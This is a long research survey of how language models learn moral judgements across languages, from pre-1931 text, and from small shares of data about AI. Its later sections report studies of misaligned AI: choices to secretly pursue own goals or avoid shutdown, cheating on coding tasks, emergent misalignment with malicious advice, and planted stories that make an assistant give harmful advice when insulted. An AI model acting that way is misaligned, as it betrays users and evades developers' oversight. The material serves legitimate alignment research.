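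The researchers conclude that similar moral reasoning can emerge from different and often local training text. This would be good evidence of redundancy, since the model would have learned much the same lesson separately from Russian and English pages. But the search matches exact runs of words, and a run of Hindi words can hardly match an English page. It would return Hindi pages even if the model had learned about betrayal entirely from English text. That is quite possible, because OLMo 2 is mainly an English model and was trained on comparatively little Hindi text.

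An influence-based search does not depend on shared wording, so in principle it could trace a moral judgement that a model gives in Hindi to an English novel. It would also face all the problems that redundancy causes within a single language. No one has tried this yet, and phrase matching can show which texts a model's wording resembles, but not which language it learned the judgement from.

### Where people agree and where they divide

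People who share a language also disagree, and a model's answers can be compared with theirs without translation. Russo, Nozza and colleagues (2026), in *The Pluralistic Moral Gap*, built the Moral Dilemma Dataset from the Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask who was in the wrong. They started with 22,451 posts from the second half of 2024 and had a language model retell each one, because models have probably memorised much of the forum. They kept only the 7.2 per cent of retellings that the model never recognised as forum material, which left 1,618 dilemmas with 51,776 human judgements.

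They put each dilemma to a model as many times as people had judged it, then measured the gap

Δ = |share of people who found the act acceptable − share of the model's answers that did|

The gap was small when at least 90 per cent of people agreed. It grew as agreement fell, and reached about 0.34 for the GPT models on dilemmas that split people evenly. The largest possible gap on an even split is 0.5, so the models often gave the same verdict nearly every time. Pooling the answers of several companies' models reduced the gap only slightly, to about 0.3.

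The models also justified their verdicts with fewer values. Nine of the ten most common values were the same for people and models, including care, honesty and respect. But the models' top ten made up 81.6 per cent of all the values they mentioned, while people's top ten made up 35.2 per cent. Autonomy alone accounted for 22.3 per cent of the models' mentions and 5.5 per cent of people's. When the prompt included a sample of the values people had used for similar topics, the models' match with human judgements improved by 64 per cent, which suggests that they could argue from a wider range of values than they normally did.

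This pattern fits the distinction between shared commitments and contested judgements well. However, it concerns assistants, and post-training may have caused some of the narrowness, since developers usually reward an assistant for giving one good answer, while a base model has to predict both sides of a dispute. The people in the dataset all use one English-language forum, so agreement among 90 per cent of them is weaker evidence of a shared commitment than agreement across the 60 societies in the ethnographic study.

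Wu and Piper (2026), in *Lessons Without Borders?*, compared the morals that people and models drew from stories in 14 languages. Readers may draw different morals from the same story, as when one reader of the fable about the ant who refuses to feed the idle grasshopper learns that hard work pays and another learns that those who have food should share it. Wu and Piper took plot summaries of 14 novels, each from a different country, and translated every summary into all 14 languages. Three people wrote a moral for each version, giving 588 in total.

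The morals readers drew from the novels were hardly more alike within a language than between languages. On a measure of similarity in meaning, pairs from different languages averaged 0.42, and pairs from the same language averaged 0.011 higher, a difference just short of statistical significance. The study used one novel per country and three readers per version, so it could easily have missed larger cultural differences. Still, most of the variation was between individual readers.

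Nearly all the models wrote morals that varied less between languages than people's did, although the prompts told the models to answer as a native speaker from the relevant country. For one story, GPT-4o used the idea of justice in 12 of the 14 languages. Models favoured themes already common among people, such as security and kindness, and neglected rarer ones, such as power and pleasure. When other readers chose between morals without knowing who had written them, they consistently preferred GPT-4o's to those written by people, including people from their own country. Wu and Piper suggest that large models may produce something like the average of many readings. Such an average can be widely acceptable but leave out what a particular group of readers would have noticed.

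### Differences in manner

Anthropic's *Claude’s values across models and languages* (July 2026) is the largest comparison of languages in ordinary use. It covers 309,815 conversations in which people asked Claude for something subjective, divided about equally between three Claude models and 20 languages. Claude labelled which of 339 values appeared in its answers, and the researchers reduced these labels to four scales. They adjusted for the task, the topic and the values the user had expressed.

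Claude's answers were warmest in Hindi and Arabic, and most rigorous in English and Russian, where it more often challenged assumptions and asked for evidence. It was most cautious in English, most deferential in Arabic, and most ready to admit its own errors in Dutch. Anthropic gives the example of two people who ask about the same business plan, one in Hindi and one in Russian, and get different impressions of how good the plan is.

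These differences mostly concern how Claude treats the person it is talking to. Someone who asks in Hindi whether to forgive a friend for revealing a secret may get more comfort, and someone who asks in Russian may get more questions about what happened. Neither would show that Claude judges the betrayal differently. The labels may also reflect features of the languages. Hindi speakers choose between several levels of politeness whenever they say "you", and Anthropic lists polite language among the signs of warmth. The four scales together capture only 15 per cent of the variation in the values Claude expressed, so they could miss a lot.

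Anthropic does not know what causes the differences. It suggests that training for consistent values may work better in languages with more data, and that the training text in some languages may include an unusually large share of professional writing. The first explanation would mean that Claude learned the same values in Hindi as in English, but less completely. The second would mean that it learned somewhat different values from Hindi text.

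Jain and Chopra (2026), in *Language Models Entangle Language and Culture*, provide some evidence for both. They gave five models 20 requests for advice, written to contain no cultural clues, in English, Chinese, Hindi, Hebrew, Swahili and Brazilian Portuguese. After they translated all the answers into English, another model could usually identify which culture an answer assumed, and this tended to be the culture associated with the original language. So the models drew on different material in different languages. But every model gave its best answers in English, and the answers in Hindi, Hebrew and Swahili were consistently worse. To check for bias in the scoring, Jain and Chopra translated some English answers into Hindi. These scored higher than answers first written in Hindi.

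### Whose morality the models agree on

Models trained separately on Arabic, Chinese, Czech, English and German text scored simple acts in much the same way, and their scores matched people's ratings. For shared commitments, this gives little support to critics who argue that the volume of web data mostly repeats the morals of the people who write the most. The English score for "Traitors like you!" came closest to approval of treachery, but it was almost certainly a misreading. English-speaking writers dominate most corpora, but a model would learn much the same about theft or violence from them as from anyone else. The separate models were small and shared some translated training data, so this evidence is only suggestive.

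The critics have a better case on contested judgements. English-language models predicted the views of people in rich Western countries best, and assistants gave more uniform answers than people did, both across languages and on questions that members of a single forum disagreed on.

Contested judgements also shift easily when the data changes. Ramezani and Xu fine-tuned GPT-2 on individual answers to the World Values Survey and tested it on combinations of country and topic held out of training. Its correlation with the survey rose from 0.27 to 0.83, while its correlation with English speakers' ratings of widely accepted norms fell from 0.80 to 0.71. A modest amount of new text changed the model's estimates of contested judgements much more than its estimates of widely shared ones. The comparison is a little unfair, because the new text was largely about disputed topics and contained nothing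 designed to overturn the accepted norms.

Uniform answers from a multilingual model are weak evidence of redundancy, and weaker evidence for the critics than they seem, because shared parameters can carry an English judgement into Chinese regardless of what the Chinese text contains. Confucius thought that a son should not report his father for stealing a sheep, and Chinese writers may still weigh loyalty to a father differently from English ones. A model trained on both languages could hide this difference by giving the same answer in each. Finding out what a model would learn about this case from Chinese text would require testing one trained on Chinese alone.

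## What models trained on text from earlier centuries judge right and wrong

Czech and Arabic speakers today read many of the same translated novels and news stories, which weakens the evidence from agreement between their languages. Using a corpus that ends in 1930 rules out much more borrowing, because nothing in it can come from the web, although the web includes older works such as the Bible, the Grimms' fairy tales and many Victorian novels. If a model trained only on such a corpus condemned a man for selling his friend's secret, that would show the judgement can be learned without any modern text.

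### A modern network retrained on old books

Schramowski, Turan and colleagues (2020), in *The Moral Choice Machine*, made an early attempt at this. They used a network that turns each sentence into an embedding, a list of 512 numbers that reflects its meaning. To score an action such as killing people, they compared a question about it with two opposite answers:

score = cos("Should I kill people?", "Yes, I should") − cos("Should I kill people?", "No, I should not")

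Here cos is the cosine between two embeddings, so a positive score means "yes" is the better fit. The score is an average over ten questions, such as "Is it okay to…?" and "Is it polite to…?".

They then trained copies of the network further on different collections of English text: books from three periods, Reuters news from three periods, and a mixture of religious books and the constitutions of 193 countries. The table shows how some of the roughly 125 actions ranked, with 1 the most approved.

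| Action | Books 1510–1699 | Books 1700–1799 | Books 1800–1899 | Religion and constitutions | News 1987 | News 1996–97 | News 2008–09 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steal money | 103 | 104 | 112 | 110 | 102 | 122 | 101 |
| Kill people | 75 | 98 | 122 | 67 | 107 | 123 | 84 |
| Love my parents | 18 | 13 | 44 | 35 | 22 | 83 | 70 |
| Divorce my wife | 47 | 28 | 123 | 96 | 123 | 115 | 125 |
| Go to church | 110 | 73 | 57 | 11 | 94 | 19 | 27 |
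| Be moral | 19 | 32 | 113 | 121 | 27 | 68 | 53 |

Stealing money ranked low in every collection, while the ranks of divorce and churchgoing varied widely. Killing people ranked near the middle for the religious and constitutional texts, which include the Ten Commandments, so the rankings don't support Schramowski and colleagues' conclusion that every collection strongly condemns it. Being moral ranked close to the bottom for the same texts. In the earliest books, torturing a friend was the third most approved action. These results probably reflect the method more than the morals of the period, because the score depends on how pleasant the words are. The researchers could make harming people look acceptable by describing the victims as good, nice, friendly, positive, lovely, sweet and funny.

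The results were not independent of modern text either, because the network had already learned from web forums, news and Wikipedia. The word "divorce" never appears in the 1987 news, yet the network retrained on that news ranked divorcing one's wife 123rd. That ranking must have come mostly from the earlier training, and the consistent judgment of theft could have come from it too. *ProgressGym* (2024) has the same limitation. Its models are meant to stand in for people of each century from the 13th to the 21st, but they are versions of Llama 3, a modern model, trained further on text from each century.

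### Slavery and democracy, decade by decade

Xie, Ferreira Pinto and colleagues (2019), in *Text-based inference of moral sentiment change*, avoided this problem by using word embeddings that other researchers had learned separately from each decade's books, from 1800 to 1999. They took known words for virtues and vices, averaged the embeddings within each class, and asked which average a new word was closer to:

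p(c | q) ∝ exp(−‖q − m(c)‖)

Here q is the new word's embedding, m(c) is the average for class c, and ‖ ‖ is the distance between them. "Slavery" began near the border between virtue and vice and moved steadily towards vice, with a drop around the 1860s, the decade of the American Civil War. "Democracy" moved towards virtue.

The known words came from a modern dictionary based on Moral Foundations Theory. The method therefore assumes that betrayal was already a vice in 1800 and measures how other words moved relative to it, so it can't show whether the judgement of betrayal itself changed. It also measures which words are used together, not what writers thought. The word "Jew" gained moral associations over the two centuries, and the closest category was degradation. That association could have come from writers who despised Jews or from writers who condemned that contempt.

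Moral sentiment about one person can change much faster. Ramezani, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *An unsupervised framework for tracing textual sources of moral change*, measured how newspapers wrote about figures such as Bill Clinton, then recalculated the result without the articles on one topic to see whether the earlier sentiment returned. An opinion of a politician may depend on a few months of articles about a scandal, which makes it far easier to remove than a judgement about betrayal in general. (They did not retrain a language model on the remaining articles.)

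### Models that start from old text

Researchers train vintage models from scratch on text from before a chosen date, so these models have no modern training to carry over. The largest described so far is talkie, which Levine, Duvenaud and Radford trained on English books, newspapers, journals, patents and court cases from before 1931 (*Introducing talkie*, 2026). They also trained a second model, with the same design and amount of computation, on FineWeb, a collection of modern web text.

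*A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) describes TypewriterLM, a model trained almost entirely on books from Harvard's libraries. For *Wieszcz-XIX*, Kocur (2026) trained three small Polish models, mostly on newspapers and magazines.

| Model | Text from | Training text | Parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Talkie | before 1931 | 260 billion tokens | 13 billion |
| TypewriterLM | 1700–1913 | 54 billion tokens | 7.2 billion |
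| Largest Polish model | 1800–1918 | 6.7 billion tokens | 349 million |

In Reblitz-Richardson's study of training checkpoints, probes could separate sentences about betrayal from neutral ones after a small model had been trained on about 8 billion tokens of mostly modern text. The English corpora used to train talkie and TypewriterLM are both much larger than that, so these models were probably trained on enough text to learn the distinction, provided that old text teaches it about as well.

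The developers of all these models warn that they can produce offensive text. Kocur gave two of the Polish models the opening phrase "The Jewish question in Galicia". The middle-sized one continued with an antisemitic stereotype of the period, the Jewish tavern-keeper who spreads drunkenness and is unfit for public office. The largest produced text in the style of a population study, with made-up numbers.

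That prompt invited prejudice, so Kocur also tried neutral openings taken from documents that mentioned no national, ethnic or religious group. The largest model mentioned such a group in 320 of 2,577 continuations, or 12 per cent. Kocur read 32 of the 320 and judged three prejudiced. If those 32 were typical, about 1 per cent of all continuations were prejudiced, but the sample is so small that the true share could be nearly three times higher or lower. Five modern language models judged a similar set, and the highest rate of prejudice was 6.3 times the lowest, which is a concern for researchers who want to measure the morals of old text automatically.

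*Lüshi-1840* (2026) reports that a model trained from scratch on Classical Chinese produced offensive views on gender, ethnicity and social rank. We could give that model the case of the son whose father stole a sheep, and English text would not influence its answer. But its training text probably includes what Confucius and Xunzi wrote about such conflicts, so we would need to change the details of the story to keep it from reciting their answers.

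### Twelve questions for 1930

The most direct comparison of old and modern verdicts comes from a psychology experiment. *Time Machine Experiments* (Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues, 2026) tested whether talking to talkie would change how people see the past. Participants had to guess what a model would judge, and for what reason, in cases such as a wife taking a paid job although her husband earns enough for both of them.

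The researchers started with about 420 survey questions, mostly from Gallup polls of the 1930s to 1960s. They added 44 from the General Social Survey, a long-running American study, choosing the question in each subject area on which opinion had moved furthest. A question had to make sense both in 1930 and today, and to ask for a judgement and not a fact or a prediction. The part shown to participants could not contain moral words. Forty-one questions survived, and the researchers picked 12:

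- Four concerned sex and marriage: contraception, sex before marriage, same-sex relations and marriage between races.
- Three concerned who may do which job: married women in paid work, women in high political office and openly homosexual teachers.
- Five concerned life, death and force: abortion, euthanasia, the death penalty, hitting children and police permits for guns.

They sampled 25 answers per question from talkie and from GPT-5.5, OpenAI's model from earlier in 2026, and generally used one that took the model's most common side. The two models took opposite sides on ten of the 12 questions. The answers chosen from talkie called the death penalty for murder and the spanking of disobedient children justifiable, and called marriage between races "unsuccessful" on the grounds that racial differences were hostile to harmony. Talkie's sampled answers were split on spanking and euthanasia.

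The two models disagreed on 10 of the 12 questions, but these questions cannot measure how much the models agree overall. Some were chosen precisely because opinion had changed. The original pool could also have included hardly any shared commitments, because pollsters rarely ask questions that nearly everyone would answer the same way, such as whether it is wrong to betray a friend or rob a neighbour. Yakura and colleagues call the 12 a sample of contested positions and warn against applying the results to moral topics in general.

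The roughly 93 years between the two bodies of text may not explain all the disagreements, either. GPT-5.5 is an assistant shaped by post-training, while the talkie answers came from a model without it. GPT-5.5 avoided taking a side in 94 of 300 early attempts, so the researchers restricted it to two choices. Many people today would agree with talkie's answers on the death penalty, which suggests that some of the gap is between an assistant and the public rather than between centuries.

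Talkie is also an uncertain guide to public opinion in 1930. On the eight questions taken from Gallup, its answers matched the majority in the oldest available poll five times, hardly better than guessing. Those polls came years after talkie's text ends, and few of the people polled had written books. *Chronologic* (2026), a test of how well models represent the past, raises the related worry that a model trained on many documents may blend them instead of reflecting the view from any particular position in the society that produced them.

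Some of the 240 participants seem to have drawn a broader conclusion than the questions support. Before the session, those assigned to talkie rated how much people a century ago valued being kind, honest, nice and good at 5.49 out of 7, and afterwards they rated it at 4.66. Ratings in the group that talked to GPT-5.5 fell only from 5.54 to 5.39. None of the 12 questions was about whether kindness or honesty is good. Yakura and colleagues suspect that talkie's answers about women, race and sexuality lowered people's opinion of the whole period.

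### The same rules for fewer people

Participants often asked talkie whether women were equal to men or all races were equal. Several pointed out that it endorsed equality in the abstract and then judged particular groups as if they were inferior. This resembles what anthropologists and psychologists found among living people, who agree more about which acts are wrong than about which people it is wrong to do them to.

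The passage about the Polish tavern-keeper fits the same pattern. Most readers today would also think badly of someone who ruined his neighbours by selling them drink. The passage is antisemitic because it attaches that judgement to Jews as a group. A model can learn both the period's prejudice and the shared commitments behind it from the same page, so evidence of the prejudice does not show that the commitments were missing.

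Models trained on old text seem to learn different judgements about who deserves equal treatment. Old text differs from modern text on slavery, interracial marriage, and women's work and political office, and on many questions about sex and marriage. These differences are consistent with the view that a model's contested judgements depend on who wrote its training text and when.

The evidence that shared commitments hold across the centuries is weaker, because hardly anyone has looked for it. Theft kept its low rank in the retrained network, but that network had already learned from the web. Better support comes from the ethnographies that Curry and colleagues read, which were published over three centuries. Nearly every judgement they found approved of cooperation. But most of those books described living societies, and anthropologists chose what to record. As of December 2026, nobody appears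 to have published a test of whether a vintage model condemns betraying a friend.

### Later text, bad scans and modern judges

Modern text can enter an old corpus through a wrong date or a later editor's introduction. Talkie reproduces some details of the Second World War and the founding of the United Nations. Luo and colleagues traced information about the US Civil Rights Act of 1964 in TypewriterLM's output to journals that began before 1913 and kept publishing. The library records gave only each journal's first year, so later issues entered the corpus. This leak matters for moral questions because text about the Act probably includes later views on race.

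Several vintage models were tested on 1,744 historical events. By the looser of two standards, one version of TypewriterLM recognised 0.6 per cent of the events after its cutoff, but only 20 per cent of those before it, many of which its books must have covered. The low figure for later events is therefore weak evidence that no later text leaked into the training data, because a model that doesn't retain most of its training text will also show no sign of most leaks.

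Leaked values are harder to find than leaked facts. A filter can look for "penicillin" or "Hitler", but a sermon on loyalty from 1955 may contain only words that a preacher in 1905 would have used. Kocur removed 3,733 documents from the Polish collection, mostly for signs of later origin, and estimates that between 0.04 and 0.38 per cent of the remaining text is known to be later or may be. If the upper figure applied to talkie, its training data would include about a billion tokens of later writing, which may be enough to teach a model something about modern morals.

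Scanning errors could also make a vintage model look morally ignorant. Almost all of this text was scanned from paper, and ordinary scanning software makes many mistakes. Levine and colleagues found that a model trained on the software's raw output learned only 30 per cent as efficiently as one trained on human transcriptions of the same texts. Simple automatic cleaning raised this to about 70 per cent. In the Polish corpus, Kocur could not repair nine of 20 sampled passages, because the software had mixed up columns or cut off sentences. In a story about betrayal, such damage can separate the act from people's responses to it, from which a model would learn the moral judgement.

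Post-training brings in modern influence on purpose. Levine and colleagues first trained talkie to converse using old etiquette manuals, letter-writing guides and cookery books. They then had one version of Claude score its answers, and trained it further on conversations with another. They acknowledge that this makes its behaviour less true to the period. (After such training, an earlier version started writing in bulleted lists.)

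Luo and colleagues were stricter, requiring nearly every word in TypewriterLM's example answers to come from the old passage each answer was based on. This keeps out modern vocabulary but not necessarily modern values, because someone could use the same words to argue for or against votes for women. Modern models also helped choose which examples to keep. Anyone studying the morals of old text should therefore test the base models.

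### A test for the talkie twins

Comparing talkie with its twin would be much fairer than comparing it with GPT-5.5, because the two models have the same design, were trained with the same amount of computation, and have not been post-trained. talkie-lm, the developers' page for the released models, describes the twin as a tool for controlled comparisons. As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a comparison of the two models' moral judgments. Yakura and colleagues list a matched modern model among the next steps for their work.

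The experiment needs no new training. We could give both models the matched stories about kept and betrayed secrets and record each model's margin between condemning and excusing the act. A story about selling a secret to a newspaper would have made as much sense in 1930 as it does now. We could add stories about theft, broken promises and neglected children, and write a second set about contested judgements such as divorce. If models learn the shared commitments as well from old text as from the web, the two models should give similar answers to the first set and different answers to the second.

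We would have to write each story in both old and modern prose, because otherwise we could mistake a misunderstanding for a moral disagreement. When Luo and colleagues rewrote a test of everyday common sense in an older style, TypewriterLM's score rose from 36 to 40 per cent, the modern model GPT-2 XL's fell from 48 to 41, and talkie's hardly changed. A vintage model can misread even a short phrase. Yakura and colleagues found that talkie took "end a pregnancy" to mean giving birth until they added the word "deliberately".

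If talkie and its modern twin agreed about betrayal, the modern web would be unnecessary for learning that judgement, apart from any modern text that had leaked into talkie's corpus. Both models could still have learned it from a small set of sermons and moral tales, so we would also need to remove such texts and train again. Disagreement would be harder to interpret because the models' training texts differ in kind as well as age. Talkie was trained mostly on scanned print that publishers had selected, and its twin on web pages that almost anyone could have written. Training a third model on scanned books from recent decades would help to separate the effects of these two differences.

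## Whether a small share of the data can set how an AI assistant behaves

The books and newspapers in talkie's corpus don't describe AI assistants, and even modern corpora contain comparatively little text about them. Tice and colleagues tested how much that text affects a model's behaviour as an assistant. They trained models that were meant to differ only in the text about AI they learned from.

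### Four versions of one corpus

Tice and colleagues trained four models, each with 6.9 billion parameters, on 500 billion tokens of web text followed by 50 billion tokens of midtraining, at a cost of about $35,000 per model. One model got the ordinary text, and another got the text with documents about AI removed. The other two got the ordinary text plus synthetic documents, about 1 per cent of the total, which showed AIs behaving badly for one model and well for the other.

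The researchers used a blocklist to remove any document that mentioned a fictional rogue AI such as HAL 9000, an AI company or a technical term such as "transformer", and any that combined a word like "robot" with one like "dangerous". To miss as little as possible, they accepted many false positives, including a podcast transcript that mostly advertised a course on networking. The blocklist removed 9.3 per cent of the pretraining text, which they replaced with repeats of other documents.

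Language models wrote the synthetic documents, which included news stories, research papers and film plots. Each described an AI facing a tempting choice, what the AI did, and why it rejected the alternative.

The test had 4,174 two-choice questions, which Claude Opus 4.5 wrote from texts on AI safety. In one, an AI designing its successor can make it follow the developers' goals or secretly make it follow the AI's own goals. The bad option usually offers something that would help with many goals, such as more power or protection from being switched off. Claude based 2,671 of the questions on blog posts, essays and podcasts, and the synthetic documents covered the same situations. It based the other 1,503 on a textbook, and the researchers produced no documents to match them.

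The table shows how often each model chose the bad option. The last column gives the rate after the models received the same post-training, when the prompt described the model as a helpful, honest and harmless assistant.

| Training text | Covered questions | Uncovered questions | Covered questions, after post-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% | 34% |
| Text about AI removed | 31% | 22% | 28% |
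| Badly behaved AIs added throughout | 51% | 40% | 21% |
| Badly behaved AIs added only in midtraining | 67% | 60% | 42% |
| Badly behaved AIs added only after midtraining | 74% | 68% | 43% |
| Well-behaved AIs added throughout | 9% | 6% | 9% |
| Well-behaved AIs added only in midtraining | 6% | 4% | 14% |
| Well-behaved AIs added only after midtraining | 1% | 1% | 9% |

Removing text about AI reduced bad choices, and adding good examples reduced them much further, which fits the earlier evidence that adding data does more than deleting it. When bad examples ran through the whole of training, the rate of bad choices rose by only six points on covered questions and not at all on the others, an effect Tice and colleagues describe as modest. But adding about 500 million tokens of bad examples in midtraining, less than 0.1 per cent of all the text, raised the rate by more than 20 points on uncovered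 questions.

Post-training narrowed most of the gaps without closing them. Oddly, the model trained throughout on text about badly behaved AIs ended up better than the ordinary one, at 21 per cent against 34. Tice and colleagues suggest that training on examples of bad conduct makes a model easier to correct, as it did for the models trained partly on 4chan. But this model's rate was already falling early in midtraining, before any correction had begun, and they have no clear explanation for the early fall.

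### Guessing, position and resemblance

Random guessing would select the bad option half the time, so the ordinary model's rate of 45 per cent is hardly evidence of a bad character. It may mostly show that a model of this size often fails to distinguish between the options.

Small models also tend to favour an answer because of its position, and this tendency was strongest in the ordinary model. Tice and colleagues presented every question in both orders, so a model that always picked the first answer would score 50 per cent too. Suppose the ordinary model chose by position a share b of the time and otherwise behaved like the model without text about AI. Its rate would be

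0.5b + 0.31(1 − b)

This reaches 0.45 only if b is about 0.74. At that value, a model that always favoured the first answer would pick it in nearly nine cases out of ten, but most prompts produced a split no more uneven than 60 to 40. Position may therefore explain part of the gap between the two models, but probably not all of it. The comparison is also limited because each condition had only one training run and the ordinary model's pretraining came from O'Brien and colleagues' earlier project on dangerous biology.

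Guessing cannot explain rates of 1 or 74 per cent, so the evidence that added text matters is much stronger. It is less clear what the models learned from that text. The synthetic documents closely resembled the test, and even the questions they did not cover had the same format and author and similar themes. A model could do well on those questions by learning that an AI in a story about AI safety takes the cautious option.

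Tice and colleagues also tried less closely matched text, public-domain novels rewritten to include a virtuous AI, such as a *Huckleberry Finn* with a steadfast AI companion. These came to about 880 million tokens, more than the targeted documents used in midtraining, but had much less effect. The researchers point out that most of a novel's words go to plot and scenery, and that a 6.9-billion-parameter model may not be able to apply a lesson from a story set on the Mississippi to an AI in a data centre.

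Ordinary training can also produce low rates of bad choices. Olmo 3, an assistant of similar size whose developers added none of these documents, chose the bad option 13 per cent of the time with the same prompt, and the older OLMo 2 did so 8 per cent of the time. Both had far more training. A small set of documents about AI can change the answers a great deal, but a model can give good answers without that set.

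### The same documents in a reasoning model

Multiple-choice answers are also only indirect evidence of how a model behaves. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) reports a test of whether the effect extends beyond such answers, using a model about the size of o4-mini, one of the company's smaller reasoning models. The researchers trained one copy on 230,000 of Tice and colleagues' documents about well-behaved AIs (about 340 million tokens) and another on the same number of documents about badly behaved AIs. They gave a third copy neither set. They then trained all three to reason through math and coding problems, with no safety training.

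On Tice and colleagues' own questions, the three copies ranked in the expected order, but the differences were smaller. On most conversational tests, the copies trained on documents about well-behaved and badly behaved AIs scored about the same, and both did at least as well as the copy trained on neither. When the model acted as an agent, including on coding tasks it could pass only by cheating, the three copies' average scores did not differ significantly. On a benchmark of concern for human well-being, the copy trained on documents about badly behaved AIs did better than the one trained on documents about well-behaved AIs.

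OpenAI suggests that documents of either kind may make the subject of AI misconduct more prominent, which could help a model learn good conduct later. It also acknowledges that 340 million tokens may have been too few. The result still counts against the idea that a model simply imitates the AIs it has read about. If it did, copies trained on opposite stories should have behaved differently when they could cheat.

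A different kind of text had broader effects. In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) inserted comments into about 10 per cent of their pretraining documents. Each comment followed a marker for the assistant and judged the preceding text in the first person, based on a written list of principles. The comments averaged 53 tokens and made up 0.55 per cent of the training text.

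The researchers tested 3-billion-parameter models on dilemmas that the comments had not targeted. In one, an AI finds faked results in a trial of a life-saving drug, and must either report them or hide them so that patients can keep taking it. Models trained on the comments from the start ranked truthfulness and justice highest among 16 values, while the others ranked learning and creativity highest. The models given the comments from the start also chose the risky option about 19 percentage points less often than a model that got the same comments only in midtraining. This agrees with Sam and colleagues' evidence for starting early, but not with the strong effects of late training on Tice and colleagues' base models.

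The difference may come from the tests. A model can learn late in training how AIs answer a familiar kind of question, while a general ranking of values may take longer to learn. Minder and colleagues also wrote their post-training examples in the voice of the comments, and the benefits shrank when they used ordinary answers instead, so the 0.55 per cent of the data did not produce the full benefits on its own.

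### Human morality and the AI character

Tice and colleagues' filter kept about nine-tenths of the corpus, including nearly all novels without robots, so a model trained on the filtered text could still learn what people think of betrayal.

To check their questions, the researchers gave them to GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model. It chose the bad option less than 1 per cent of the time when the prompt called it a helpful, harmless and honest assistant, and 99 per cent of the time when the prompt asked what a misaligned AI would choose. The model could tell the options apart in both cases, and the character in the prompt determined which it picked.

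We can write the alignment prior in a way that separates these two things:

P(conduct | AI) = Σ P(c | AI) × P(conduct | c), summed over kinds of character c

P(conduct | c) is how likely a character c, such as a loyal or treacherous one, is to act in a given way, which a model can learn from text about anyone. P(c | AI) is how likely an AI is to have that character, and most of the evidence for it is in text about AI. Suppose a treacherous character would choose the bad option 95 per cent of the time and a loyal one 5 per cent. A model that assigned an AI a 44 per cent chance of being treacherous would choose the bad option 45 per cent of the time. Lowering that chance to 4 per cent would reduce the rate to 9 per cent without changing anything the model had learned about loyalty or treachery. The figures for the two characters are invented, but the example shows how a judgement can be repeated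 throughout the data while its application to AI depends on very little text.

The synthetic documents added in pretraining made up one per cent of the corpus but a much larger share of its text about AI. They contained 5 billion tokens. The blocklist flagged about 46 billion tokens, many of them irrelevant, so the synthetic documents equalled at least a tenth of the existing text about AI. Natural examples of AIs behaving well were rare even among the documents that Tice and colleagues labelled by hand.

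Some of their questions have no close human equivalent either. In one, an AI has to divide computing resources between safety research and work that would produce impressive demonstrations, and they count favouring the demonstrations as misaligned. For such questions, a model may have to learn the judgement, as well as the character, from text about AI.

The division between text about people and text about AI is not a clean one, though. *Story Imprinting* (2026) describes training finished assistants on short stories in which every character is human. In one experiment, GPT-4.1 learned from 6,000 stories about people giving advice. In 100 of them, someone insulted the adviser, who then gave subtly harmful advice. Afterwards the assistant gave harmful advice in 16 per cent of conversations in which a user insulted it, and in none where the user stayed polite. Without those 100 stories, the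 rate after an insult was 0.9 per cent. (More generally, small amounts of planted text can change how a model behaves.)

The assistant imitated some characters more than others. When helpful characters in the stories had one odd habit and dismissive characters had another, it picked up the helpful characters' habit more often. In another experiment, it imitated characters at elite universities more than otherwise identical characters elsewhere, although their university played no part in the plot.

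If pretraining works in a similar way, a novel about a loyal friend could directly influence an assistant to the extent that the friend resembles an assistant. Some of the repetition of moral commitments in human text would then also shape the AI character. But these experiments used small sets of stories on models that already had an assistant's character, so they show that stories can have this influence, but not how much ordinary fiction has.

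A more direct test would train four copies of the same base model, each on stories about either loyal people, treacherous people, loyal AIs or treacherous AIs. We could then ask each model to judge a person who sells a friend's secret, and to decide, as an AI, what to do with a user's secret. If stories about people changed only the model's judgement of people, and stories about AIs changed only its choice as an assistant, then judging people and acting as an assistant would be largely separate. Tice and colleagues have released their models, and they generated a billion tokens of synthetic text for about $500. With 500 million tokens of stories per model and the chip prices assumed for the removal experiment, the whole test would cost under $1,500.

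### A narrow lesson with broad effects

Training on examples that have nothing to do with AI, and apparently nothing to do with morality, can also change how an assistant behaves. In 2025 Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, another OpenAI model, on coding tasks answered with insecure code. When they asked the resulting model about unrelated subjects, it sometimes gave malicious advice or argued for enslaving humans. They called this emergent misalignment. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports that 20 per cent of answers to eight selected questions were misaligned, compared with 6 per cent of answers to a broader set of 48 questions fixed in advance.

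When Betley and colleagues presented the same code as material for a security course, most of the wider misalignment disappeared. The code was just as unsafe, but supplying it no longer betrayed the person who had asked for it. A model that could not distinguish sabotage from teaching should have reacted to both datasets the same way, so emergent misalignment is some evidence of moral knowledge.

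*Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) describes a related result by MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic. Their model became broadly misaligned after it learned to exploit flaws in its scoring. Training on documents that broke the association between such exploits and bad behaviour removed the wider misalignment.

One explanation is that a model treats its training examples as evidence about the character it is playing. Somebody who quietly hands over dangerous code is probably unpleasant in other ways, so P(c | AI) shifts towards unpleasant characters and the model's behaviour changes broadly. A rival explanation is that this breadth is a by-product of optimisation, because some of the internal changes that help the model produce bad code also happen to affect its other behaviour. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) leaves the question open. It also reports that the result varies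 with the training data: insecure code tends to make models seek control and violate privacy, while incorrect advice tends to make them recommend harmful things.

Several studies suggest that the unpleasant characters exist in the model before fine-tuning. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) found that the pattern of activity in GPT-4o that most strongly controlled the effect was one they call a toxic persona. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* examined a set of directions already present in the activations of a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model. Blocking these directions throughout fine-tuning reduced misaligned answers from 27.7 per cent to none, and adding them to the original model, without any fine-tuning, produced misaligned answers up to 45.4 per cent of the time. This fits Moskvoretskii and colleagues'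 evidence that a direction for malice forms very early in pretraining.

Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, looked for the text such characters come from. They identified features, or patterns of internal activity, that made four open models misaligned, then searched a million web documents for the ones that activated these features most. Stories about villains, domination and harmful agency kept recurring in the results. Fine-tuning on these human-written pages did not reliably make a model misaligned, but fine-tuning on synthetic questions and answers with the same content did.

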